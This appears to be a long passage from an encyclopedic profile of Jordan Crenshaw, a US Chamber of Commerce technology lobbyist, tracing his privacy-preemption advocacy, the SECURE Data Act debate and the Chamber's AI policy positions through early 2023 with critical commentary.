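# Jordan Crenshaw's career in technology policy at the US Chamber of Commerce

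## Education, early legal work and posts at the Chamber

Jordan Crenshaw is an American lawyer and lobbyist who works on technology policy for the US Chamber of Commerce (the Chamber), a private business association in Washington. He is senior vice president of the Chamber Technology Engagement Center (C_TEC), which develops the Chamber's technology positions and argues for them before Congress, federal agencies and state legislatures. His earlier work there dealt mostly with telecommunications and consumer privacy, and artificial intelligence has been a main subject since 2022.

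Nearly everything on record about Crenshaw's career before 2021 comes from the Chamber, which employs him and publishes his official biography. From 2021 on, legislative and lobbying records back up his job titles.

### The Chamber and C_TEC

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is a business organization, not a government body. In *U.S. Chamber Endorses Rep. French Hill for Arkansas' Second Congressional District* (2026), it describes itself as the world's largest such organization, with members ranging from small firms and local chambers of commerce to industry associations and large corporations. It endorses candidates for federal office and lobbies those who win. According to *U.S. Chamber of Commerce*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Ballotpedia, the Chamber wrote on its website that its "primary mission is to win legislative victories for business on Capitol Hill."

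According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page *Our Mission*, C_TEC represents technology companies large and small and acts as a bridge to other sectors that use technology, on the view that "every company is a tech company." Member companies meet in working groups on subjects such as AI, data privacy, automated vehicles and drones, where they talk to policymakers and agree on strategy. C_TEC also hosts off-the-record meetings between members and commissioners from the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). It sometimes writes model legislation for lawmakers to adopt or adapt.

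A membership that broad does not always agree. *Chamber's Liaison to Silicon Valley Battles 'Techlash'*, Alan K. Ota's 2018 profile of Tim Day, who then ran C_TEC, described a split over net neutrality, the rules that made internet providers treat all traffic alike. When the FCC voted to repeal those rules, Google and Facebook attacked the decision, while the Chamber sided with the internet providers. Day welcomed an executive from AT&T, one of the largest providers, to C_TEC's advisory board in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *US Chamber Announces AT&T's Scott Sapperstein Join C_TEC's Advisory Board*. "We're never going to be 100 percent with the tech sector," Day told Ota, and he described his job as making sure that the Chamber at least considered the sector's views. A C_TEC statement is therefore best read as the position of American business at large on a technology question, which may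 or may not be what Silicon Valley wants.

### Preemption and the patchwork

The terms "preemption" and "patchwork" recur throughout Crenshaw's public work. Preemption is a federal law's power to override state laws on the same subject. "Patchwork" is the Chamber's word for differing state laws on one subject, each of which a national business must obey.

In early 2021, *Statement of the Chamber Technology Engagement Center* (Crenshaw, 2021) described the state of data privacy law to a North Dakota legislative committee. In California, an online shoe store, for example, could sell a customer's data until the customer opted out. North Dakota's HB 1330, the bill before the committee, would have required the store to get consent first and let customers enforce that duty through class actions. Under a model then before Hawaii's lawmakers, the store would have needed consent only for browsing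 history and location. Only California's rule was in force, but if the other two had also passed, the store would have had to work out where each customer lived and follow three procedures, or apply the strictest rule to everyone.

A preemptive federal law would replace the three rules with one, which would help the store but hurt residents of any state whose own rule was stricter. That is why much of the argument over preemption concerns what the federal rule would contain. Congress can also set a minimum that states may exceed, which protects consumers in the stricter states but leaves the store's problem largely unsolved. The Chamber wants a single national standard instead.

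The Chamber wants a national law to be lenient as well as uniform, and it usually argues for both together, although the arguments are separate. A federal law with North Dakota's consent rule and class actions would end the patchwork of state laws just as a milder one would, but Crenshaw told the committee that a national law should leave enforcement to government agencies and give companies a chance to fix violations before any penalty.

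State business groups make the same argument. In *Legislative Update Week 6*, the Greater North Dakota Chamber told its members that it agreed with the US Chamber on HB 1330 because state-by-state rules create compliance problems for businesses and confuse consumers. The US Chamber applied the argument to self-driving vehicles as well as privacy. Under Day, C_TEC supported a House bill that would have barred states and localities from regulating the vehicles' design, construction or performance.

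How much state privacy laws differ has changed over time. *It's time to pass the SECURE Data Act*, a 2026 Washington Examiner opinion piece supporting a federal privacy bill, says small businesses are still guessing which state laws apply to them. But it also says that twenty states, with more than 135 million people, have enacted what it calls the "Consensus Privacy Approach." If those states share one approach, a small business faces less variety among them than it would have under the competing models of 2021.

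### Before the Chamber

Crenshaw earned his undergraduate and law degrees at the College of William and Mary in Virginia, according to his official U.S. Chamber of Commerce biography, *Jordan Crenshaw*. He told TheBridge, a networking community for people in technology, policy and politics, that he waited tables and tended bar through college. Neither the Chamber nor the legislative and lobbying records give dates for his degrees, early jobs or move to the Chamber, so the order of those jobs is uncertain.

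Two of the jobs were in Virginia's state government, one with the state Senate leadership and one in the attorney general's office. Another was at the US Department of Labor's Office of Administrative Law Judges, which hears disputes such as miners' claims for black lung benefits and whistleblower complaints. Crenshaw also worked for the National Right to Work Defense Foundation, a private group that gives free legal help to employees who object to compulsory union membership or dues. The Chamber calls all of these "roles," which could mean anything from internships to senior staff jobs.

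Crenshaw assisted with discovery at McGuireWoods, a large law firm with roots in Richmond, Virginia. Discovery is the pretrial stage of a lawsuit, in which each side has to hand over documents and answer the other's questions. Some cases concerned environmental nuisance, which covers harms such as pollution or smells that spoil the use of someone's property. Others arose under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act.

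Congress passed that act in 1991 to curb aggressive telemarketing. It restricts sales calls, automatically dialed and prerecorded calls, and unsolicited faxes, and regulators and courts have applied it to text messages. Anyone who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500 per call, and a court can triple the sum if the caller broke the law knowingly. A class action over 100,000 calls puts at least $50 million at stake. Becca Wahlquist (2016) addressed a Senate committee about the act on the Chamber's behalf in *Written Testimony of Becca Wahlquist*.

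Lawyers call this kind of enforcement a private right of action, which lets individuals sue without waiting for a government agency to act. Crenshaw has since argued against including one in privacy laws, including in North Dakota. He had helped with discovery in such litigation, but that work gives only a limited view of it, and the Chamber's official policy would have required anyone in the post to make the same argument.

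The biography also describes Crenshaw in this period as an attorney focused on environmental issues and consumer privacy laws. He holds a Virginia law license and a privacy credential called the CIPP/US, short for Certified Information Privacy Professional, United States. The International Association of Privacy Professionals awards it to people who pass an exam on American privacy law, including federal and state statutes, government access to data and workplace privacy.

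### From the telecommunications committee to senior vice president

The earliest Chamber post mentioned in Crenshaw's biography is head of the Telecommunications and E-Commerce Policy Committee, which dealt with federal policy on privacy, cloud computing, broadband, broadcasting and online trade. The committee made the Chamber's policy on most technology issues, according to the Federalist Society's biography of Jason Goldman, another Chamber lawyer who managed it. The Chamber now lists telecommunications and e-commerce among C_TEC's groups, so Crenshaw's move from the committee to C_TEC was probably a smaller change than it sounds.

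C_TEC seems to have grown out of an office called the Center for Advanced Technology and Innovation (CATI). *Chavern to exit U.S. Chamber to pursue tech job* (Williams, 2015) described CATI as a San Francisco outpost for recruiting members from the technology sector, which the Chamber had found hard to attract. Its head, David Chavern, planned to leave in March 2015. Day, previously a lobbyist for the data company Teradata, then joined as vice president under a new president, Amanda Eversole, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Tim Day Joins US Chamber of Commerce*. A June 2016 filing about internet-connected devices (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2016) lists both of them under CATI. By 2018 Day was a senior vice president and head of C_TEC, which had almost the same declared purpose as CATI, to promote technology's role in the economy and policies that create jobs. CATI was most likely renamed C_TEC,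 but this is inferred from the people and the dates.

Day's departure is just as hard to date. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Tim Day* page calls him a former senior vice president but doesn't give the date he left. Crenshaw did not succeed him immediately. Tom Quaadman, an executive vice president of the Chamber, spoke about C_TEC's plans for 2021 in October 2020 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *US Chamber Unveils 2021 Technology Policy Agenda*, 2020). Quaadman was C_TEC's executive vice president in March 2021, when he welcomed a federal privacy bill (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *US Chamber Praises National Privacy Bill Introduced Rep DelBene*, 2021), and still held that post in June (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *C_TEC Statement on House Science Markup*, 2021).

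Crenshaw introduced himself to the North Dakota committee on February 9, 2021, as C_TEC's executive director and policy counsel. By late July he was a vice president. He signed a letter to the House science committee with that title, and the Chamber used it on July 28 in *C_TEC Statement Applauding Introduction of the SAFE DATA Act* (2021). *Trustworthy AI* (2023), the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's record of a September 29, 2022, hearing, gives the same title. He had been promoted to senior vice president by September 26, 2023, when the Chamber used that title in *New Internet Regulations Would Threaten Connectivity to All Americans* (2023).

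Crenshaw now has Day's former title, but perhaps not the same job. Ota described Day as the head of C_TEC and the Chamber's bridge to technology companies. The Chamber describes Crenshaw as leading the day-to-day operations of C_TEC's policy team and managing its privacy working group. A Chamber speaker biography written when he was still vice president lists nearly the same duties, so his second promotion may have changed his rank more than his work.

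Virginia's lobbying records confirm the newer title. VPAP's *Jordan Crenshaw*, a page kept by the nonprofit Virginia Public Access Project, shows that Crenshaw registered on October 28, 2024, as a senior vice president and employee of the Chamber, to lobby the state government, where he had once worked, on AI legislation. VPAP's *Jordan Crenshaw* (2025) shows a later registration, dated December 8, 2025, that adds privacy, data centers and general technology issues. The latest dated use of the title is in *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), which he wrote to House members on June 3, 2026, in support of a national privacy law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's undated *Chamber Technology Engagement Center* page, which includes that statement among its newest items, also lists him as senior vice president.

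### How Crenshaw describes the job

The fullest account in Crenshaw's own words is a 2022 profile on TheBridge. There he describes C_TEC as the digital-age version of how the Chamber has brought business leaders and government together for over a century, and gives the example of the AI commission the Chamber launched that year.

Crenshaw thinks companies and policymakers each lack knowledge the other has. He says companies need to follow events in Washington, state capitals and abroad, and those that do will adapt faster. Because policymaking is complicated, associations with experience of it often have to "stand in the gap for innovators." Policymakers, meanwhile, deal with too many subjects to learn the details of every business they may regulate. For example, he says a data protection law with harsh enforcement may be popular, but unless companies and their associations explain how data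 helps public safety, lending and medicine, lawmakers may unknowingly damage those uses.

The point about overloaded lawmakers is plausible, and a small company can hardly keep a lawyer in every capital. But associations also use this argument to promote their own services. C_TEC similarly tells startups on its mission page that they can concentrate on their technology while it works on the laws. An association that informs lawmakers about unfamiliar subjects also chooses which information to give them. In his North Dakota testimony, Crenshaw began with the benefits of data during the pandemic, including contact tracing and faster loans for small businesses, then turned to fraud prevention and wildfires. All three reports cited for that part of the testimony were C_TEC's own.

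## Privacy, broadband and cybersecurity work

Most of Crenshaw's record before AI concerns consumer privacy. The Chamber came to favor a federal privacy law only in 2018. In comments to the federal government that year, it acknowledged that it had previously preferred to let companies regulate themselves. It attributed the change to high-profile data incidents, Europe's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act.

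### California's law and the model bill

California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law in June 2018. It lets residents find out what data a business has collected about them, have the data deleted and stop its sale. That September, the Chamber published ten privacy principles, the first of which was a single nationwide framework. C_TEC's Tim Day acknowledged that this was a defensive move, according to Axios' *Businesses push for national privacy rules* (2018). The Chamber worried that other states would follow California.

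The U.S. Chamber of Commerce next released a model bill, the *Federal Consumer Privacy Act* (2019), on February 13, 2019, and revised it that June. The Chamber said it had worked with nearly 200 organizations to draft it. The bill would have required companies to post a clear notice of how they collect, use and share personal information. Companies would also have had to tell customers who asked what categories of data they held, why, and what kinds of third parties received them. Customers could have told a company to stop sharing their data with third parties or to delete it.

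Both of those rights had many exceptions, thirteen for sharing and fourteen for deletion. Most covered ordinary needs such as completing a purchase, catching fraud or recalling a product. The last exception on sharing was much broader, allowing "other lawful purposes compatible with the context" in which the customer gave the information. The strength of the right to opt out would have depended on how regulators interpreted "compatible."

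The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have enforced the law. It would have had to give companies time to fix any violation that was not willful or reckless, and customers could not have sued. The bill would also have overridden any state or local rule, including the right to sue for damages under state tort law, to the extent that it concerned the privacy or security of personal information.

The bill exempted small businesses, as the federal government defines them in each industry, from its duties. But it would have overridden the state laws that applied to them, including rules on data breaches, so small businesses would have gained the most from the bill and their customers the least.

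Day was the Chamber's spokesman for both the principles and the bill. Crenshaw is connected to them through the privacy working group he manages. According to his Chamber biography, the group has nearly 300 member companies and trade associations and is responsible for developing model privacy legislation and principles. He may well have helped write the 2019 bill, but the biography does not include the date he took over the group.

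### North Dakota's HB 1330

Crenshaw applied these positions to a North Dakota bill, HB 1330, in testimony on February 9, 2021. Four Republican representatives had introduced the bill in the state House that January. According to the law firm Hinshaw's *Proposed North Dakota Law Would Require Consent for User Data Sales* (2021), it would have required users' consent, given with a separate click, for the sale of each type of "protected data". The types included location, browsing history, health conditions, gambling habits and number of followers.

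A company that broke the rule would have owed each user at least $10,000, or $100,000 if it did so knowingly. The lower figure is twenty times what the Telephone Consumer Protection Act allows per call. A class action over selling the data of 1,000 residents without consent would have cost a company at least $10 million.

According to Centraleyes, a compliance software company, the lead sponsor, Tom Kading, told the committee that ordinary people cannot follow every bill the way lobbyists do. He also predicted that the industry's witnesses would call for federal or Californian rules instead.

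Crenshaw asked for a federal law but objected to parts of the bill, including its consent rule. He told the committee that none of the major state models required consent for all data sharing, and that a leading Republican bill in the US Senate required it only for sensitive data.

He also objected that HB 1330 had no exceptions, and said it should have protected fraud prevention, anti-money-laundering work, research and commercial credit reporting. The criticism was fair, although the bill restricted only sales. A bank could still have searched its own records for fraud, but it might have lost access to data it bought from others.

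Crenshaw relied on a report by the Chamber's own Institute for Legal Reform, which argues that private lawsuits let plaintiffs' lawyers, rather than expert regulators, set policy, produce different rulings in different courts, and lead to large settlements that do little for the people whose privacy was at stake. The report also argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages new technology. Crenshaw added that lawmakers in Washington state and Virginia had rejected private suits. His testimony did not answer the objection that an agency with few staff may leave many violations unpunished.

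His last objection was to the patchwork of state laws, and he cited the costs of California's. A study for the state's attorney general had estimated that complying with the privacy regulations would cost businesses $55 billion in total, and up to $50,000 for a firm with 20 or fewer employees. But a national law with the same duties would cost businesses about as much, so these figures for one state's law don't show how much a patchwork adds.

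The committee voted 12 to 1 against the bill the same day, with one abstention, according to IAPP's *Proposed opt-in law voted down by ND House committee* (2021). The full House defeated it 75 to 19 on February 18, as Open States' *HB 1330* (2021) shows.

Crenshaw can't take sole credit for that result, and the bill might well have failed without him. Centraleyes counted nine industry representatives who testified against it. The State Privacy and Security Coalition opposed it on behalf of 29 companies and seven trade associations in *Oppose House Bill 1330* (2021). Wireless carriers opposed it through CTIA's *Oppose House Bill 1330* (2021), and carmakers through the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *HB 1330* (2021). Advertising groups wanted an opt-out system and no private suits, according to MediaPost's *North Dakota's Proposed Opt-In Privacy Law Needs Overhaul, Ad Industry Argues*.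 The bill was also poorly drafted. A witness for the Internet Association pointed out that it regulated the sale of data without defining "sale."

According to the Greater North Dakota Chamber, the US Chamber also told the committee that a comprehensive federal policy was closer than ever. More than five years later, Crenshaw was still asking Congress to pass one.

### The Consensus Privacy Approach

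By 2024 Crenshaw was presenting most state privacy laws as a model for Congress. In a January article for RealClearPolicy, *What Congress Can Learn From the States on Data Privacy*, he urged Congress to copy the "Consensus Privacy Approach," the Chamber's name for a family of state laws that began in Virginia and at the time covered 95 million Americans. These laws let people see, correct and delete their data, and refuse automated processing in important decisions such as lending, housing and employment. Companies need consent to use sensitive data, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

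The Chamber's 2019 bill had no right to correct data and no consent rule for sensitive data, so its position had since moved some way toward consumers, probably because many of its members already had to obey such rules. Its position on preemption and private lawsuits had not changed. It also did not want agencies to make up for the lack of a national law. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Raises Concerns About CFPB and FTC Privacy Approach* (2023), Crenshaw said the absence of such a law did not justify the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the FTC exceeding their powers.

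In August comments to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, Crenshaw (2025) argued that a federal privacy law should cover only companies that handle data on more than 200,000 people, or on more than 50,000 if at least half their revenue comes from selling it. Crenshaw opposed exempting state biometric privacy laws or broad health privacy laws from preemption. States could keep their general consumer protection and civil rights laws, as long as nobody used them to bring what was really a privacy claim.

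In the comments, the Chamber also explains why it rejects Maryland's law, which limits companies to sensitive data that is "strictly necessary" for a product the customer asked for, even if the customer consents to more. Crenshaw argued that this limit could block data that companies use to detect fraud or need for complying with anti-discrimination laws.

### The SECURE Data Act

In 2026 House Republicans introduced a bill close to what Crenshaw had asked for. The SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413) would let people correct and delete their data and opt out of its sale, of targeted advertising and of profiling that leads to decisions with legal effects. Companies would need consent to process sensitive data. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the law. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the bill on June 3, and Crenshaw sent a written statement in support. Republicans generally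 favored the bill, but two questioned how consent would work, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

The preemption clause covers state laws that relate to the bill's provisions, and both sides attach great importance to that wording. It is much broader than the wording of an earlier proposal, the American Privacy Rights Act, which would have overridden only what the federal law "covered." Crenshaw explained that courts read "covering" narrowly, so a state rule survives unless federal rules deal with substantially the same matter.

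Opponents agree that the preemption clause would override state laws, and they object to it for that reason. Bonta, Kemp, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act*, wrote to congressional leaders on behalf of attorneys general and consumer and privacy agencies in 17 states. They warned that the clause could displace laws on data breaches and data disposal, and even those that keep judges' home addresses private. They want a federal minimum instead, like those in existing federal laws on health and children's privacy. They also argued that preemption would freeze the rules until Congress acted again, whereas California was able to extend its medical privacy law to health apps in 2013.

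Californians would lose the most under the federal bill. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026) describes a state tool, launched that January, that lets residents tell every data broker to delete their information in one step. More than 280,000 people used it in the first few months. The federal bill would create a national registry of brokers but no such tool. It would also let companies charge for or ignore a person's requests after the first two each year.

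The Chamber replies that the bill "mirrors" the protections states already offer. Crenshaw expanded on this in the Washington Examiner a week after the hearing, answering critics who call a preemptive law a "race to the bottom." He wrote that the bill would extend privacy rights to 150 million people who have none under state law and give residents of Utah and Iowa new rights to opt out of targeted advertising and profiling. It would also protect the data of teenagers under 16.

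These would be real gains, but the bill lacks a protection that some of the states Crenshaw cites already have. His statement names Virginia, Texas, New Jersey, Oregon and Kentucky as examples of the consensus. Texas, New Jersey and Oregon are among twelve states that make companies honor opt-out signals, a browser setting that refuses data sales on every site at once. The federal bill would only have the Commerce Department study these signals for three years. The attorneys general of Virginia, New Jersey and Oregon signed the letter against the bill.

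A federal law that set only a minimum standard would also give privacy rights to the 150 million people who have none under state law. Their situation is a good argument for a federal law, but not for overriding stricter state laws. To justify overriding them, the Chamber has to rely on its other argument, that differing state laws cost businesses too much.

### The $1 trillion estimate

Crenshaw's usual evidence for that cost is an estimate by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favors preemption. In *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*, Castro, Dascoli and Diebold (2022) calculated that if all 50 states passed their own privacy laws, businesses would pay $98 billion to $112 billion a year to deal with the laws of states other than their own, or more than $1 trillion over ten years. Small businesses would bear $20 billion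 to $23 billion of the yearly cost, or at least $200 billion over the decade.

To reach these figures, Castro and colleagues counted how many of 15 kinds of privacy restriction each state adopted between 2003 and 2021. They added other states' restrictions, weighted by those states' shares of national advertising, consumer products and consumer finance. They then adjusted for how heavily each industry relies on data, measured by its software spending per worker, and estimated how industry earnings changed as restrictions increased.

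The result is, as Castro and colleagues call it, a "rough cost projection." The model gives every restriction equal weight, however minor, and counts losses to businesses but not benefits to consumers. It also assumes 50 distinct laws, while Crenshaw himself says that twenty states now share one approach. Castro and colleagues argue that even small differences between similar laws are costly, because companies need lawyers and engineers to check each one. That is plausible, but twenty similar laws could still cost far less than the headline figure.

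Crenshaw has not always quoted the estimate accurately. His written testimony to the House science committee in September 2022 gave the small-business share as $200 million instead of $200 billion. This looks like a slip, since the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *It's Time to Get Serious About National Data Privacy Legislation* (2022) gave the correct figure that January, as did his later writing. Leaving out the time span is more misleading. The 2024 article includes the ten-year period, but the 2025 comments and the 2026 statement give only the $1 trillion, which a reader could easily take for a yearly cost or the cost of a single bill.

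### Broadband and cybersecurity

Much less is on record about Crenshaw's own part in broadband and cybersecurity. The telecommunications committee he once led covered broadband, among other subjects, and the Chamber named him in a September 2023 statement against new internet regulations. The Chamber also ran a seven-figure advertising program against what it called the Biden administration's "regulatory overreach" in broadband, but did not mention Crenshaw in its notice about the program. His clearest statement on cybersecurity is a short part of the 2025 privacy comments, where he supported a national duty to maintain reasonable data security and asked Congress to give legal protection to companies that follow recognized security standards.

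## How AI became a main subject, 2022 to 2023

C_TEC had a policy on AI three years before Crenshaw presented it to Congress. In July 2019 it formed an AI working group of member companies (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *US Chamber's CTEC Announces AI Working Group*, 2019). That September it published ten AI principles, which more than 50 companies had helped write (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *US Chamber Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles*, 2019). Tim Day was the spokesman for both announcements.

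The first principle is that governments alone cannot make AI trustworthy and should work with companies, universities and civil society through a voluntary process. Other principles on MeriTalk's list are that governments should consider existing rules and take a risk-based approach, with stricter regulation for uses that could do more harm. For instance, software that helps decide who gets a mortgage would face more rules than software that recommends films, which would face few or none.

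In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to write a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. In comments that C_TEC submitted in September 2021, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) commended NIST for taking the lead. NIST released the first version of the framework in January 2023.

The framework helps organizations identify, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems, including risks to individuals and society. Elham Tabassi, who led the work at NIST, gave the example of a cancer-screening tool. Its makers would have to ask whether it is accurate, whether it works worse for some groups of patients, and whether an outsider could extract the private medical data used to train it. They would also need to explain its results differently to doctors, technicians and patients. But the framework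 is voluntary, and NIST cannot enforce it.

### The AI Commission

The Chamber launched its Commission on Artificial Intelligence Competitiveness, Inclusion, and Innovation in January 2022 and asked it for independent, bipartisan recommendations on regulation, jobs and international competition. The chairs were former House members John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and Mike Ferguson, a New Jersey Republican. The final report, *Commission on Artificial Intelligence Competitiveness, Inclusion, and Innovation* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2023), describes five field hearings in Austin, Cleveland, Palo Alto, London and Washington. The commissioners heard 87 expert witnesses and invited written comments.

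Ten commissioners served under the chairs. Five worked for companies (Bank of America, IBM, LinkedIn, LiveRamp and Salesforce), three for think tanks and two for universities. None came from a union or a civil rights group, although the Commission heard witnesses from both. Doug Bloch of the Teamsters union said that talk of robots taking jobs was mostly hyperbole, and that supervision by algorithms was the bigger threat to the workers he represented.

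According to its cover, the report represents the views of the Commission only, but C_TEC was closely involved. C_TEC's president, David Hirschmann, wrote the foreword, and C_TEC answered the Commission's request for comments on how the law should define AI. A definition in a 2018 defense law covered systems that work in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that learn from experience. C_TEC suggested changing the "or" to "and," so that only software that learns would count. The Commission recommended that definitions focus on systems that learn and adapt over time, and cited C_TEC as its source.

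A law with the narrower definition might not cover a fixed formula that screens job applicants, even though such a formula can treat them as unfairly as one that learns. Recommending that definition also fits poorly with another of the Commission's recommendations, that laws should focus on how people use AI and with what results, not on the technology.

Crenshaw's documented role was to speak publicly about the Commission's work, especially to Congress. He was not a commissioner. He may have done more inside C_TEC, but Tom Quaadman, its executive vice president, signed the main letters on AI in this period, which list another employee, Michael Richards, as the contact.

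### Crenshaw's written case to Congress

Crenshaw testified before the research subcommittee of the House science committee on September 29, 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The hearing was about how to manage the risks of AI. The other witnesses were Tabassi; Charles Isbell, dean of computing at Georgia Tech; and Navrina Singh, founder of Credo AI, a company that helps organizations monitor their AI systems.

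Crenshaw's written statement, *Testimony of Jordan Crenshaw* (2022), begins with privacy. He argued that Congress should pass a preemptive national privacy law because AI depends on data. He cited the $1 trillion estimate and a Chamber survey in which nearly a quarter of small businesses planned to use AI. Of those, 80 percent said limits on access to data would harm them.

He also warned that a badly written privacy law could make AI less fair. A bank that wants to know whether its lending software treats Black applicants worse, for example, needs data on applicants' race. This was one of his objections to the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a House bill that would have let the FTC bar some collection and use of data. The concern is reasonable, but Congress could address it with an exception for fairness testing, whether or not the law overrides state privacy laws.

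Crenshaw next argued in his statement for voluntary standards, on the grounds that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. Besides the NIST framework, he pointed to the safety self-assessments that companies developing automated vehicles can send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. More than two dozen companies had done so, and he said the assessments gave the public valuable information. However, each company decides what goes into its assessment, and a company with something to hide need not send one. Isbell gave the subcommittee a reason to doubt that goodwill is enough. He said researchers had made progress on protecting AI systems from attackers, but companies had put little of it to use, largely because they lacked incentives. He thought these incentives would have to come from requirements set by the market or by policy.

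Crenshaw then turned to the FTC, which was considering economy-wide rules on privacy, security and automated decisions. He wanted it to wait until NIST had finished the framework and Congress had said how it wanted to make AI policy. NIST was due to finish within months, but Congress could take much longer, and the FTC would have to do without general rules in the meantime.

Crenshaw wrote that AI "does not exist in a legal vacuum." A lender that discriminates breaks the law whether a person or a program makes the decision. He wanted regulators to keep working sector by sector, since the risks differ between fields such as medicine and banking, and to remove rules that hold AI back. He also wanted states and cities to avoid creating a patchwork of AI policies, a point that became central to his later work. He asked Congress to follow up on the American COMPETE Act, under which the Commerce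 Department and the FTC were to survey existing AI rules and standards. That survey would have tested his claim by showing any gaps in existing law.

Crenshaw added that fear of legal liability already gives companies a reason to manage AI risks. That is true of many companies, but the argument is awkward for the Chamber because, in privacy law, it had spent years trying to prevent the private lawsuits that create much of that liability.

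The Chamber's 2022 statement ends by asking for government help with AI, mostly through spending. Crenshaw asked for more money for AI research and for science and mathematics education, wider access to government data, shared computing for startups and universities, and support for open-source tools. In a C_TEC and Deloitte survey of business leaders, 70 percent supported government spending on basic AI research.

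### "A race we must win"

In his spoken statement, Crenshaw put more weight on foreign competition. He said that China and Russia had agreed to cooperate on AI before the invasion of Ukraine, and that the United States could not let countries without democratic values set the world's standards. "When it comes to AI, we are in a race we must win," he told the subcommittee. The line became the headline of a trade press report, *US Chamber's Crenshaw* (McCarty, 2022).

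He supported it with a Chamber poll in which 85 percent of Americans said the United States should lead in AI, and nearly as many thought it was the country best placed to develop ethical standards. Few people would say their country should fall behind, and the result does not show whether they think strict or lenient rules would keep it ahead. Crenshaw was also careless with economic figures. He told members that AI would have a $16 trillion impact on the global economy by 2030, but his written statement said $13 trillion.

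### Questions from the subcommittee

Most of the questions to Crenshaw concerned NIST. He praised the agency for its public meetings and repeated rounds of comment, and recommended its approach to other agencies, according to the transcript from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. He also urged more American participation in international standards bodies, which he said competitors were trying to pack. Frank Lucas, the senior Republican on the full committee, asked whether companies would adopt the framework on their own or need incentives. Crenshaw called the framework promising and expected companies to support it, but did not say whether they would need incentives.

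Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, asked whether the Chamber would support a US law regulating AI. Crenshaw replied that it was "premature to get into prescriptive regulation," except on consumer privacy. He said NIST should finish its work first and that the Commission was still considering the matter.

Crenshaw thought voluntary guidance could have some force. He told Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican, that agencies can act against a company that announces it follows a guideline and then does not. This is a check on false claims, although it also gives a cautious company a reason to avoid making promises.

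Haley Stevens, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the hearing, said companies were facing criticism for failing to regulate themselves. Crenshaw answered that senior executives, not only engineers, had to take part in decisions about AI. He said some companies were writing their own ethical frameworks and hiring full-time ethicists, and that the Cleveland Clinic had hired one as it began using AI to treat patients. McNerney was pleased to hear about the ethicists but wondered how to make that attitude part of corporate culture generally, since he doubted anyone could regulate it.

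Singh was less confident that companies could regulate themselves. She said those she worked with were "still struggling with what does good look like," even when they tried. They saw the value of reporting on how their AI systems behave, but many did not publish because they did not know how their competitors would compare. Singh therefore wanted government standards that required disclosure. Credo AI would probably gain customers from such a requirement, but her explanation is convincing. If the first company to publish its failures looks worse than silent rivals, a voluntary framework leaves that problem in place, while a rule requiring all of them to publish removes it.

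Crenshaw and Isbell both called for public education about AI, though with different aims. Crenshaw said the Chamber had learned that "the more people know about AI, the less scared" they are. He based this on a poll in which knowledge of AI correlated with trust in it. That may be because learning about AI reassures people, or because people who already like it learn more about it. Isbell wanted people to have tools to "monitor the monitors" and to know enough to notice when companies were studying and influencing them, knowledge that might well make them more worried.

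Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, asked about the second half of the century. He wanted to know whether anyone was researching how to get useful computers while preventing general intelligence, self-awareness, or ambition and a survival instinct. Tabassi knew of no such research. Isbell said that people discussed these questions all the time, but he knew of no large research program to prevent general intelligence, partly because "we have no idea how to get there from here." Researchers worked on the simpler question of preventing harm. Crenshaw and Singh did not speak, and Sherman did not call on either by name.

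### The White House Blueprint

Five days after the hearing, Crenshaw responded to the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, in which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy set out five principles for automated systems. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI Blueprint Could Handcuff America's Ability to Compete on the Global Stage* (2022), he said that some of the blueprint's recommendations could make the country less competitive globally if policymakers turned them into rules. He objected that it defined "automated systems" so broadly that basic computing could face the same oversight as highly complex decision systems. He said that AI should instead follow voluntary, risk-based frameworks like NIST's, but that the country needed a national privacy law.

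Quaadman expanded on these objections two weeks later in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Director Prabhakar* (2022). He complained that the White House had not consulted widely enough, since its only formal request for information was about biometrics. The criticism was fair, because the document covered much more than biometrics and NIST had consulted more widely.

Quaadman's other complaints were weaker. The Blueprint called for giving outside evaluators, including journalists, unfiltered access to AI systems. Quaadman dismissed this as pointless while there were no agreed standards for auditing the systems, but a company that assesses its own system under a voluntary framework lacks those standards too. He also faulted the Blueprint for including data privacy, which he called a distinct issue from AI, but less than three weeks earlier Crenshaw had put a privacy law first in his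 testimony on trustworthy AI.

The Chamber continued to oppose the Blueprint. In February it filed freedom of information requests about the document with six federal agencies, according to *U.S. Chamber Submits FOIA Requests to Force AI Bill of Rights Transparency* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2023). In August it opposed calls to make the Blueprint mandatory. Quaadman pointed out in *U.S. Chamber Warns Mandating AI Bill of Rights Undermines Global Competitiveness* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2023) that the administration itself had described the Blueprint as a white paper, not government policy.

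### The Commission's report

The Commission published its report on March 9, 2023. It predicted that virtually every business and government agency would use AI within 10 to 20 years, and warned that failing to regulate AI would harm the economy and might diminish individual rights.

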